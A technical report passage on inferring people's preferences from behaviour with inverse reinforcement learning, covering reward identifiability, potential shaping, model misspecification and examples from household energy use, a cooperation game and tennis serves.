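Cofler and colleagues inferred their rewards with AIRL, then ran a test that closely follows the three-step procedure. They sorted households into eleven groups of 3,098 to 24,088 and inferred separate rewards for four of the groups. In their model, the state includes the weather, the time and the household's surroundings, and the action is how much to raise or lower consumption every four hours. They used May to July to infer the rewards and held out the last two weeks of April and the first two weeks of August, in the years for which they had the data.

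For the test, they froze the reward network, trained a new policy on the held-out weeks and ran it. Keeping the old policy would have tested the reward and the policy together. A poor result from a new policy points more directly to the reward, although the training could still be the cause.

They scored the rollouts on five quantities:

- the distribution of consumption levels
- the distribution of changes from one period to the next
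- total consumption
- the correlation with real consumption every four hours
- the correlation with real daily consumption

The two correlations are essential because a simulated household that used the right amounts of electricity at the wrong hours would still perfectly match the distribution of levels and the total.

Cofler and colleagues combine the five numbers into one weighted score and report the test results in supplementary material. A combined score makes it easier to choose between models but harder to see what is wrong with one, because accurate totals can offset bad timing. They had also used this score to choose their training settings, on households held out from the training months, so the April and August weeks are the better test. They say that a network with more memory could improve how the model reproduces patterns within the day.

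Two weeks contains 84 four-hour steps, which is long enough for errors to accumulate. The researchers chose such a short window so that they could assume people's preferences hadn't changed. That assumption is less safe in August, when many Italians are on holiday, so a bad score could mean either that the reward was wrong or that the households were away. A good score would be more informative, particularly if it was better than the score from repeating the previous week's consumption.

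### Cleaning a river in groups of five

The last study used a reward designed by hand. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared people and artificial agents in Clean Up, a simple video game for groups of five. Players earn points by picking apples in an orchard. Apples grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and players can clean the river only by leaving the orchard. Everyone benefits from a clean river, so each player is tempted to let the others clean it.

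The 120 human participants played seven episodes in which they could recognise each other and see how much everyone had recently cleaned, and seven in which the other players all looked alike and this information was missing. Half of the groups began with the anonymous condition. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition, giving every agent the reward

$$r=\text{apple reward}-\alpha\max(\bar c-c,0)-\beta\max(c-\bar c,0)$$

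where *c* is the agent's own recent cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. They drew $\alpha$ between 2.4 and 3.0 for each agent and $\beta$ between 0.16 and 0.20, so cleaning less than average costs far more than cleaning more than average. These are fixed weights on measurable features, but nobody estimated them from people's choices. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the information about other agents' cleaning.

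People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when they could recognise each other. Both also took turns at the river more and divided it into territories less. The researchers report an F statistic for each effect, which compares the difference between conditions with the leftover variation. Dividing F by the sum of F and its residual degrees of freedom gives the share of variation that the condition accounts for, once differences between groups are set aside:

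| Effect of being identifiable | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| More cleaning | 39% | 78% |
| Higher group score | 22% | 87% |
| Less territorial behaviour | 31% | 58% |
| More turn-taking | 9% | 71% |

All four effects go in the same direction for people and agents, but they are much clearer for the agents, especially for turn-taking. Some of this difference is expected, because each agent had 100 million steps of practice, while people had a tutorial and fourteen short episodes. The settings also differed: apples grew back at different rates for people and agents, growth stopped at different levels of river pollution, and people's episodes had twice as many steps. The researchers checked that individual gain conflicted with the good of the group in both versions. But the raw numbers of apples and cleaning actions aren't comparable, so the study can test the direction of effects but not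 their size.

Some of the four effects are stronger evidence than others. The designers gave the agents a motive that depends on knowing how much others clean, then took most of that knowledge away, so the fall in cleaning is unsurprising. An earlier version of the study, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), calls the effect on cleaning expected. It treats turn-taking and territories as the "crucial test", because the reward has no term for either and earlier experiments on reputation gave no predictions about them.

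Hughes and colleagues don't claim that only their model fits. They argue that agents in earlier models of cooperation in Clean Up wouldn't respond to anonymity, because they don't need to know who is who. This is plausible, but running those models with and without anonymity would have provided a stronger comparison than the argument alone.

They also note that the agents end up receiving little of their total reward from the reputation terms, and conclude that these terms mainly help the agents discover cleaning during training. But small penalties don't establish this, because the terms may still be what keeps the agents cleaning, just as drivers may keep to the speed limit because of fines they never pay. Removing the reputation terms from trained agents and continuing the training would show whether the cleaning lasts without them.

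It is unclear how much the turn-taking depends on reputation. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn in this game than dividing up territory. When a cleaner goes back to the orchard, the apples soon become scarcer, which is a clear signal that someone else should go to the river. Five players wandering at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate territories long enough to learn that this works. If that is the whole explanation, agents with different motives would take turns too, and the match with people's behaviour would be evidence more about the layout of the game than about the weights. However, McKee and colleagues report that agents in earlier studies of Clean Up developed different strategies depending on the motive their designers gave them, some based on space and some on time.

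## Different weights that produce the same behaviour

An agent trained on the savers' weights may match people on every measure in the previous section, including transitions, long streaks and the spread between people. A researcher who concludes that $w_{spend}=1$ and $w_{safe}=2$ are what people care about relies on three premises:

1. An agent with these weights behaves as people do.
2. People choose in the way the estimation assumed, with the same softmax rule, discount factor and noise scale, and with correct beliefs about what follows each action.
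3. No other weights would lead to the same behaviour under those assumptions.

Many different sets of weights lead to exactly the same behaviour. Even with unlimited data and the generous assumption that the model of choice is correct, the researcher could be sure only that the agent behaves as people do, not that its weights are the right ones.

### Four explanations for one record

The savers' log-odds of saving are $0.9w_{safe}-w_{spend}$, and people who save in 69% of months have log-odds of 0.8. Any weights that satisfy this equation will do:

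| $w_{spend}$ | $w_{safe}$ | What the person cares about | Months with saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Enjoys spending but values security more | 69% |
| 0 | 0.89 | Values security and is indifferent to spending | 69% |
| −0.8 | 0 | Dislikes spending and is indifferent to security | 69% |
| −1.7 | −1 | Dislikes having savings but dislikes spending even more | 69% |

A record of 100 months, 69 of them with saving, has a log-likelihood of −61.9 under all four pairs of weights. A million more months wouldn't distinguish the pairs, or even reveal the signs of the weights, because any given record is equally probable under all four. Rollouts from the four agents would also be indistinguishable, whatever the researcher measured.

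Rewards that imply the same behaviour in a given environment are called observationally equivalent. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of someone who moves from A to B and may like B or dislike A.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a policy provides fewer independent numbers than there are rewards to find. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so even a perfectly known policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state. Rust's bus problem, with 90 mileage bands and two actions, has 180 rewards but only 90 observable log-odds.

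Listing a few features reduces the number of unknowns. The savers have only two weights, and two log-odds would be enough to find both weights if each gave a different equation. But the savers' log-odds are the same whether their savings are low or high, so the researcher has only one equation for two weights.

### Potential shaping

The reward with weights (−0.8, 0) is the reward with weights (1, 2) with its timing changed, although the two seem to describe very different people. Someone with weights (1, 2) who saves this month gets 2 points next month for having high savings, which are worth $0.9\times2=1.8$ points this month. Suppose the researcher rewrites the reward so that saving earns 1.8 points immediately and having high savings earns nothing. Spending still earns 1. Subtracting 1.8 from both rewards gives 0 for saving and −0.8 for spending, which are the rewards of someone who only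 dislikes spending.

This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. For any function *h* of the state, it adds $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to the reward for moving from *s* to *s'*. Here *h* is 2 for high savings and 0 for low savings:

| Savings and action | Reward under (1, 2) | Shaping | Constant | Reward under (−0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, save | 0 | +1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
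| Low, spend | 1 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| High, save | 2 | −0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| High, spend | 3 | −2 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

To see why shaping never changes the best policy, add up the extra rewards along any path of *n* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\right]=\gamma^n h(s_n)-h(s_0)$$

Every state in the middle of the path cancels out, because it contributes the same amount once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As the path gets longer, $\gamma^n h(s_n)$ shrinks to zero and only $-h(s_0)$ is left. That term depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

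Softmax policies need a slightly longer argument, which Kang gives in full. Try subtracting $h(s)$ from the old action values, so that $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-h(s)$. The log of summed exponentials then also falls by $h(s)$, so $\tilde V(s)=V(s)-h(s)$. Putting this and the shaped reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

$$r(s,a)+\gamma E[h(s')]-h(s)+\gamma E[V(s')-h(s')]=Q(s,a)-h(s)$$

The trial values therefore solve the equation, and since it has only one solution, they are the correct values. In the softmax rule, the factor $e^{-h(s)/\sigma}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

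The converse also holds for rewards that depend on the state and action. If two rewards give the same softmax policy, then $\sigma\log\pi(a|s)$ equals $Q_1(s,a)-V_1(s)$ and also $Q_2(s,a)-V_2(s)$. Setting these equal and writing out the *Q*s gives

$$r_2(s,a)=r_1(s,a)+\gamma E[h(s')]-h(s),\qquad h=V_1-V_2$$

so the two rewards differ by potential shaping and nothing else. The constant of −1.8 in the table is no exception. It is what shaping adds when *h* is 18 in every state, because $0.9\times18-18=-1.8$.

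The value of *h* must be zero at a state that ends the process, so it can no longer be 18 everywhere. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of route and activity choice, accordingly treats constant shifts as harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

### A reward copied from the policy

The extreme case is $\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)$, the replacement reward that van der Laan and colleagues use and that Rawat and Rust call a "trivial estimator". With a noise scale of 1, an agent trained on it matches people perfectly. In each state, the agent's expected reward plus its entropy bonus is

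$$\sum_a\pi_{agent}(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{agent}(a|s)}$$

This is minus the KL divergence between the agent's policy and people's, so the agent does best by copying people in every state.

Yet this reward generally isn't the true one. The softmax rule implies that

$$\log\pi(a|s)=r(s,a)+\gamma E[V(s')]-V(s)$$

so it is the true reward after potential shaping with $h=V$. For savers with weights (1, 2), *V* is about 21.7 with low savings and 23.7 with high savings. Saving from a low balance therefore gets $0+0.9\times23.7-21.7=-0.37$, which is the logarithm of 0.69. Spending gets −1.17 in either state. These are the rewards of the person who dislikes spending by 0.8 and doesn't care about security, minus a constant 0.37 a month.

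The log-policy reward already includes the future benefit of each action. An agent trained on it with a discount factor of zero would behave exactly like one trained with a discount factor of 0.9. Anyone who read the reward as a list of what people care about would mistake actions people choose for their later benefits for things they value in themselves.

The construction also doesn't require people to have any preferences. Suppose someone rolls a die each month, spends on a five or a six, and otherwise saves. The log-policy reward is −0.41 for saving and −1.10 for spending. An agent trained on it also saves in two thirds of months, and the researcher could report that this person prefers saving to spending by 0.69 points. Any policy that gives every action some probability has a reward of this kind, so a perfect match alone can't show that the inferred reward caused the behaviour.

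Cao and colleagues prove that one could go further and choose any value function *v* at all. For each one there is exactly one reward that gives both that value function and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma E[v(s')]+v(s)$$

The log-policy reward is the case where $v=0$.

### What different records can determine

How much remains unknown about the reward depends on what the researcher observes. For several kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards would remain indistinguishable even with an unlimited amount.

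An optimal policy without noise leaves the most open. A second reward $r_2$ has the same best actions as the true reward if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$r_2(s,a)+\gamma E[\Psi(s')]\le\Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when *a* is one of the true best actions. In words, one can choose any value for each state, set the reward of the best actions so that they just achieve it, and give every other action any lower reward. If the savers had no noise and saved every month, the researcher would learn only that $0.9w_{safe}$ is greater than $w_{spend}$. Weights of (1, 2) and (1, 200) would fit equally well.

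A softmax policy is more informative because it shows how often people choose the worse action. If the noise scale is known, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, so the savers' inequality becomes the equation $0.9w_{safe}-w_{spend}=0.8$.

A reward that can also depend on the next state adds another ambiguity, because only its average over next states affects the policy. If the household's stocked cupboard has a one-in-four chance of being bare tomorrow, losing 4 points on finding it bare is the same on average as losing 1 point every evening whatever it finds. A researcher who sees only people's paths also can't learn anything about the rewards for situations that nobody can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general states and actions, including continuous ones, so the ambiguity isn't limited to problems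 small enough to list in a table.

Comparisons between path fragments can reveal much more. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds of preferring fragment $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$ are $(G(\zeta_1)-G(\zeta_2))/\sigma$, where *G* is a fragment's discounted total reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the noise scale $\sigma$ is known, comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Their set includes the empty fragment, whose total is zero. Comparing a single step with the empty fragment therefore gives that step's reward, although it would be a strange comparison to ask a person to make.

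Comparisons reveal more than choices because a choice is always between actions in the same state, where $h(s)$ cancels. A questionnaire can compare a month of saving that begins with high savings against one that begins with low savings. With a noise scale of 1, people with weights (1, 2) prefer the month that begins with high savings in 88% of answers, compared with 71% for weights (0, 0.89) and 50% for (−0.8, 0). The monthly records of these people would never differ, but asking this one question enough times would tell them apart.

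But the answers still can't distinguish the weights if every question compares two complete futures that both begin with low savings, because shaping changes both totals by the same $-h(\text{low})$. Short clips from the same starting point have a similar problem if people also consider what happens after a clip ends. When someone with weights (1, 2) chooses between a month of saving and a month of spending, they pick spending 73% of the time if they count only that month. If they also count the savings they would have afterwards, they pick it 31% of the time, the same as in their monthly record.

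| Record | What the researcher learns about the savers' weights |
|---|---|
| Best policy without noise | $0.9w_{safe}>w_{spend}$ |
| Softmax policy | $0.9w_{safe}-w_{spend}=0.8$ |
| Noisy comparisons of complete futures that begin with low savings | $0.9w_{safe}-w_{spend}=0.8$ |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible fragments | $w_{spend}=1$ and $w_{safe}=2$ |

Noisy answers are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. Someone who never errs always prefers the month with high savings, whether the difference is 2 points or 0.1. When people sometimes err, the rate of inconsistent answers shows the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, so recovering the weights depends partly on an assumption about how people make mistakes.

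Even then, the questions have to vary enough. In a linear model, each question gives a difference between the feature totals of its two options, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) states the usual requirement that these differences span as many dimensions as there are weights. If every extra month of spending in a questionnaire comes with one month less of high savings, the researcher can learn only $w_{spend}-w_{safe}$, no matter how many people respond.

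### When the ambiguity is harmless

Not knowing which reward is correct does no harm if all the remaining candidates give the same answer to the researcher's question. In the notation of Skalse and colleagues, let $f(r)$ be the data that a reward *r* produces and $g(r)$ the result the researcher wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if

$$f(r_1)=f(r_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(r_1)=g(r_2)$$

If the researcher wants the savers' best policy without noise, the ambiguity doesn't matter. Every pair of weights that gives log-odds of 0.8 makes saving better than spending, so the best policy is to save every month. More generally, Skalse and colleagues find that softmax behaviour is enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

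It is also enough for comparing policies that start from the same state, because shaping changes their values by the same amount. The gap between always saving and always spending is therefore 8 points under all four pairs of weights.

But the ambiguity matters a great deal when deciding whether to give the savers money. A gift that raises someone's savings from low to high is worth $w_{safe}$, which is 2 points to a person with weights (1, 2), nothing to someone who merely dislikes spending, and a loss of 1 point to someone with weights (−1.7, −1). Adding $-h(s_0)$ to the value of every policy leaves their ranking unchanged when the starting state is given, but it changes the comparison between two starting states. The weights can also affect predictions if the available actions or their consequences change.

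Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise hold in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred preferences must match a person's actual preferences if the aim is to understand that person, but not if the aim is only to imitate them.

### Assumptions that select one answer

Researchers who need a single set of weights have to add an assumption. For the savers, some common ones lead to quite different answers, all of which fit the record equally well:

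| Added assumption | $w_{spend}$ | $w_{safe}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A month of spending is worth 1 point | 1 | 2 |
| Saving has a reward of zero, whatever the current savings | −0.8 | 0 |
| The reward depends only on the current savings | 0 | 0.89 |
| Both weights are probably close to zero, with equal normal priors | −0.44 | 0.40 |

**A reference action.** Economists often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang shows how the rest follows. If the reference action $a_s$ has a reward of zero and $\sigma=1$, the softmax rule and the soft Bellman equation combine into

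$$V(s)=\gamma E[V(s')\mid s,a_s]-\log\pi(a_s|s)$$

This contains no unknown rewards, so the researcher can solve it for *V* and then work out every *Q* and reward. With saving as the reference action, $V=0.9V+0.37$ in both states, which gives $V=3.7$ and a reward of −0.8 for spending.

To get the true weights (1, 2) this way, the researcher would have to set the reward for saving to 0 when savings are low and to 2 when they are high. But the difference between those two numbers is $w_{safe}$, the weight the researcher wanted to find.

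In a one-off choice, only the differences between the options' rewards matter, so giving one option a reward of zero is usually harmless. In a sequence of choices, the rewards available in a state also affect how attractive it is to move there. Setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state therefore assumes something about how the states compare. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) calls this assumption "famously *not* free" in dynamic discrete choice. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), economists often make it because they rarely have data on rewards. The assumption seems most credible when the reference action means leaving for good, such as giving up on a serialized story.

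**Rewards that depend only on the state.** AIRL can assume that the reward depends only on the state by splitting the score it learns into a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. Kang shows that this split recovers the true reward if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and visited, and training reaches its exact solution. In the savings example, transitions are deterministic and each state can lead to either state. If training succeeded, AIRL would assign high savings a reward 0.89 points higher than low savings. The fit would be perfect whether or not people cared about spending, but the 0.89-point difference would be right only for people who are indifferent to it.

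All the weights that satisfy the savers' equation have the same likelihood, so a Bayesian researcher's choice among them depends entirely on the prior, no matter how long the record of behaviour is.

Such choices can also depend on arbitrary units. Suppose a researcher prefers the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave few nonzero weights. For the savers, this rule selects (−0.8, 0) over (0, 0.89), because 0.8 is slightly less than 0.89. But if the researcher counts weeks of high savings instead of months, at four weeks to the month, 0.89 per month becomes 0.22 per week. The rule then selects (0, 0.22), which implies that people care only about security.

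A prior can help more when it has testable consequences. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last period, keeping each reward for as long as it can explain the behaviour before introducing a new one.

Suppose the savers know that their savings will become worthless after a certain month. Saving has no future benefit in that last month, so the log-odds of saving are $-w_{spend}$. People with weights (1, 2) then save only 27% of the time, while people with weights (−0.8, 0) save 69% of the time. If the saving rate drops to 27% that month, constant weights of (1, 2) explain the whole record. Someone who disliked spending could produce the same record only by starting to enjoy it in the last month. It is reasonable to prefer the constant weights, which don't require that coincidence,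 but people's tastes do sometimes change when something is about to end.

Shehab and colleagues note that researchers generally don't agree on how to choose among the rewards that fit, and often choose by heuristics or by what they need the reward for. For interpreting weights, it seems better to report the whole range that fits and say which assumption selects a particular point.

### Checking whether the features settle the weights

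With a short list of features, a researcher can check for this problem before interpreting any weight. The Hotz-Miller method gives an expected discounted total of each feature, $R(s,a)$, for taking action *a* now and behaving as people usually do afterwards. In each state, subtract the totals for one action from those for another:

$$x(s)=R(s,a)-R(s,b)$$

Apart from a known correction for the shocks, the log-odds of *a* against *b* are $w\cdot x(s)/\sigma$, so each state gives one linear equation for the weights. The researcher collects the differences $x(s)$ for every state and pair of actions as the rows of a matrix. If the rank of the matrix, meaning its number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of weights, the behaviour determines the weights. If the rank is lower, some change in the weights has no effect on behaviour.

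For the savers, the row comparing saving with spending is (−1, 0.9) in both states, so the matrix has rank one, although there are two weights.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a related condition for data from two environments and note that fewer features make the reward easier to identify. They also warn that a rank is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Suppose such errors changed the savers' rows to (−1, 0.90) and (−1, 0.88), and the observed log-odds were 0.80 and 0.84, a difference well within sampling error for 100 months. The rank would then be two, and the only solution would be the nonsensical weights $w_{spend}=-2.6$ and $w_{safe}=-2$.

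A more robust check is to fix one weight at several values, re-estimate the others each time, and compare the likelihoods. For the savers, the log-likelihood is −61.9 whether the researcher fixes $w_{spend}$ at −0.8, 0 or 1. If the likelihood is nearly flat, the data may not determine the weight, even when the rank is technically high enough.

More varied circumstances can solve the problem. Suppose the savers' employer tops up their savings to a high level in some months, whatever they do, and they know in advance which months these are. Spending then does not reduce their security, so the row for those months is (−1, 0) and the log-odds of saving are $-w_{spend}$. If people save in 27% of these months, $w_{spend}$ is 1, and the ordinary months then give $w_{safe}=2$.

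This works only if there really are just two weights and both are constant. Suppose the top-ups come in December, when spending is worth 1.5 points to people instead of 1, and they save in 18% of those months. The researcher concludes that $w_{spend}$ is 1.5 in every month and that $w_{safe}$ is $(0.8+1.5)/0.9$, or about 2.6. Two weights can always fit two different equations, so the model matches people's behaviour perfectly. More data would only shrink the standard errors around the wrong weights.

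A third kind of month might expose the mistake. If the employer tops up savings with a 50% chance in June, the row for June is (−1, 0.45). The wrong weights predict log-odds of −0.35, or saving 41% of the time. People who enjoy spending no more in June than in an ordinary month would save 48% of the time, and enough data would reveal the difference. However, if they enjoy spending slightly more in June than in an ordinary month, at 1.25 points, their log-odds are also −0.35 and the June data can't reveal the mistake.

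## Errors in the assumed model of how people decide

People's choices depend on what they believe, how well they plan and what they are used to doing, as well as on what they want. Every estimator has to assume something about these other influences, and so far this report has treated those assumptions as correct. A false assumption of this kind is called misspecification, and it usually causes errors in the inferred weights.

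### A false belief about saving

Suppose a group of households has $w_{spend}=1$ and $w_{safe}=4$, so they value security twice as much as the savers in earlier sections. They also wrongly believe that saving works only half the time, and that otherwise their savings will be low next month anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1, their log-odds of saving are

$$0.9\times0.5\times4-1=0.8$$

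so they save in 69% of months, exactly like the earlier savers.

An analyst who assumes accurate beliefs and sets $w_{spend}$ to 1 will infer $w_{safe}=2$. An agent trained on these weights in the real environment saves in 69% of months, as the households do, and matches their streaks and transitions. An agent trained there on the true weights would learn that saving always works and so would save in 93% of months. The comparison with behaviour therefore favours the wrong weights.

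Only the product of $w_{safe}$ and the believed chance of success affects what these households do. Their recorded choices fit a weight of 2 if they are certain of success, 4 if they believe the chance is one half, or 8 if they believe it is one quarter. By assuming certainty, the analyst would value the gift of savings from the previous section at 2 points, when it is worth 4 to these households.

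In the previous section, months in which an employer topped up people's savings let the analyst determine both weights, but they don't help here. Savings will be high in those months whatever the households do, so their false belief makes no difference and they save 27% of the time. The analyst correctly infers $w_{spend}=1$ from those months, but then infers $w_{safe}=2$ from the ordinary months, when the false belief does affect saving.

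Real households would soon notice that saving always works. If their belief were true, ten months of saving without a failure would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. False beliefs can last much longer if they concern rare events, such as losing a job, or options that people never try.

Poor planning can distort the inferred weights in the same way. Households with $w_{safe}=4$, accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.45 would also save in 69% of months. Habit can produce a weight on something people don't care about. The habit-driven population in the section on comparing behaviour saved 75% of the time after a month of saving and 55% after a month of spending. People who have just saved have high savings, so a researcher might add a feature for saving when savings are already high. Its estimated weight would be 0.9, although these people are only repeating what they did last month.

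Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume that people's beliefs are accurate.

### Which errors the weights can tolerate

No model of human choice will ever be completely right. Skalse and Abate observe that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. They therefore ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to faulty conclusions about the reward. For each standard model, including optimal choice and the softmax rule, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how people's behaviour may differ from the model if the inferred reward is to be equivalent to the true one. They derive another set of conditions for when the inferred reward only needs to be close.

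The savers show why some errors do less harm than others. Suppose people save in 69% of ordinary months and 27% of top-up months. The weights that an analyst infers then depend on the assumed model:

| Assumed model | $w_{spend}$ | $w_{safe}$ | $w_{safe}/w_{spend}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale 1, discount factor 0.9, accurate beliefs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise scale 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
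| Belief that saving works half the time | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A wrong discount factor or a wrong account of people's beliefs changes the inferred rate of exchange between spending and security, but a wrong noise scale does not. The best policy in all four rows is to save every month, so an analyst who needs only that policy can tolerate any of these errors.

Mistakes about which options people have can be especially damaging. Suppose the invented household from the first section values its time at 10p a minute, and the shop is closed on 90% of the evenings when its cupboard is bare. The household has to order on those evenings, and on the other 10% it orders 38% of the time and walks to the shop the rest, so it orders 94% of the time overall. An analyst who thinks the shop is always open will infer that the household's time is worth 19p a minute.

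Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that errors in the assumed model of how people decide can be catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced those errors. This suggests that an imperfect model can still be worth improving.

### Discounting that leads to changes of mind

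Most estimators assume exponential discounting, with a constant discount factor $\gamma$. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In that model, a reward *t* periods away counts $1/(1+kt)$ as much as the same reward now, where a larger *k* means steeper discounting.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefits in the period after that have a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with $k=1$, the plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ at the start, more than the 0 for going home. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so they would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to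 such reversals.

Someone who doesn't foresee the reversal will buy the membership and never use it, while someone who does will stay home without buying it, unless they can hold themselves to the plan. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting and sees someone pay and then go home would have to conclude that the person doesn't mind paying the fee, or enjoys it.

Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, knowing how they discount and exactly how they behave generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy. If people discount exponentially, softmax behaviour is enough to identify it.

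A variation on the gym example shows how the information gets lost. Suppose the person foresees their own future behaviour and follows the softmax rule with a noise scale of 1. Two quite different rewards then lead to the same choices:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | −0.55 |
| Exercising | −16 | −6 |
| Benefits | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of buying | 39% | 39% |
| Chance of exercising after buying | 27% | 27% |
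| Value at the start of buying and then exercising | 1 | −0.22 |

After buying, the choice depends only on the reward for exercising plus half the benefits, which is −1 in both columns. At the start, the reward for exercising is weighted by a half and the benefits by a third, so the best plan is to join and exercise under reward A but to stay at home under reward B. With exponential discounting, the value of exercising seen from the start is $\gamma$ times its value seen from the gym, so the two rewards could not lead to different plans in this way.

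### Preferences and irrationality

Each of these examples has one particular error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a researcher can infer about preferences from behaviour without assuming anything about how people decide. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway.

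For the household that orders a delivery whenever its cupboard is bare, the possible explanations include these:

| Explanation | What the household wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To avoid fees, lost time and missed dinners | Plans ahead and picks the best action |
| Reversed | To pay fees, lose time and miss dinners | Plans ahead and picks the worst action |
| Greedy | To do exactly what it does in each state | Picks the best action for tonight alone |
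| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |

Scientists often deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Their argument that this doesn't help goes as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the person's policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
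2. The greedy and indifferent explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest.
3. The reversed explanation is the ordinary one with two added minus signs, so it is about equally simple.
4. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This takes information beyond the policy, so the program is probably longer.

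The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Even without it, the third step means that a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what people want from the exact opposite. Observing people in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a single planner can specify behaviour in all of them.

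Armstrong and Mindermann say that to infer preferences, researchers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone can't supply these. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is making a mistake, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. For example, assuming that people don't systematically choose what they like least would rule out the reversed explanation.

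Such mild assumptions don't settle the harder cases. Someone who saves in 69% of months might want security moderately and have accurate beliefs, or might want it twice as much and doubt that saving works. Both explanations are sensible, so the researcher needs evidence about what people believe to choose between them. Researchers can also learn how people decide from tasks where the goal is already known, then use this to infer their preferences elsewhere. Skalse and Abate report that an early attempt to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

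### Two explanations of tennis serves

Professional tennis is a useful case because the players' goal is fairly clear. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen et al., 2024) assumes that servers want to win the service game, and studies whether they serve to the receiver's left, right or body. If a server is mixing directions optimally, each one must give the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would do better to use the best direction more often. The paper's tests rejected equal chances for most of the elite pairs it examined. It calculates that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, if Djokovic didn't adapt.

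An analyst who assumed that servers' beliefs were accurate and let the reward vary would have to explain these serves as a preference for certain directions. Anderson and colleagues instead kept the reward fixed and inferred how often servers believe each kind of serve lands in and wins the point. They fitted three models, in which the server considers only the current serve, the current point, or the whole service game.

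For ten elite pairings, the one-point model fitted best in four cases, the one-serve model in three and the whole-game model in one. In the other two, a purely statistical description fitted better than all three. The whole-game model often required beliefs that were far too pessimistic. For Nadal serving to Roger Federer, these beliefs implied that Nadal would win 64% of service games, but he won 79%.

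The study concludes that the poor choices come mainly from wrong beliefs rather than an inability to optimise. With accurate beliefs, Nadal would have practically the same chance against Djokovic by looking only one point ahead as by planning the whole game. But the evidence for the wrong beliefs comes partly from the serves they are meant to explain. The estimation looks for beliefs that make those serves nearly optimal, so a habit or a taste for certain serves could show up as a false belief, which is the reverse of the savers' problem.

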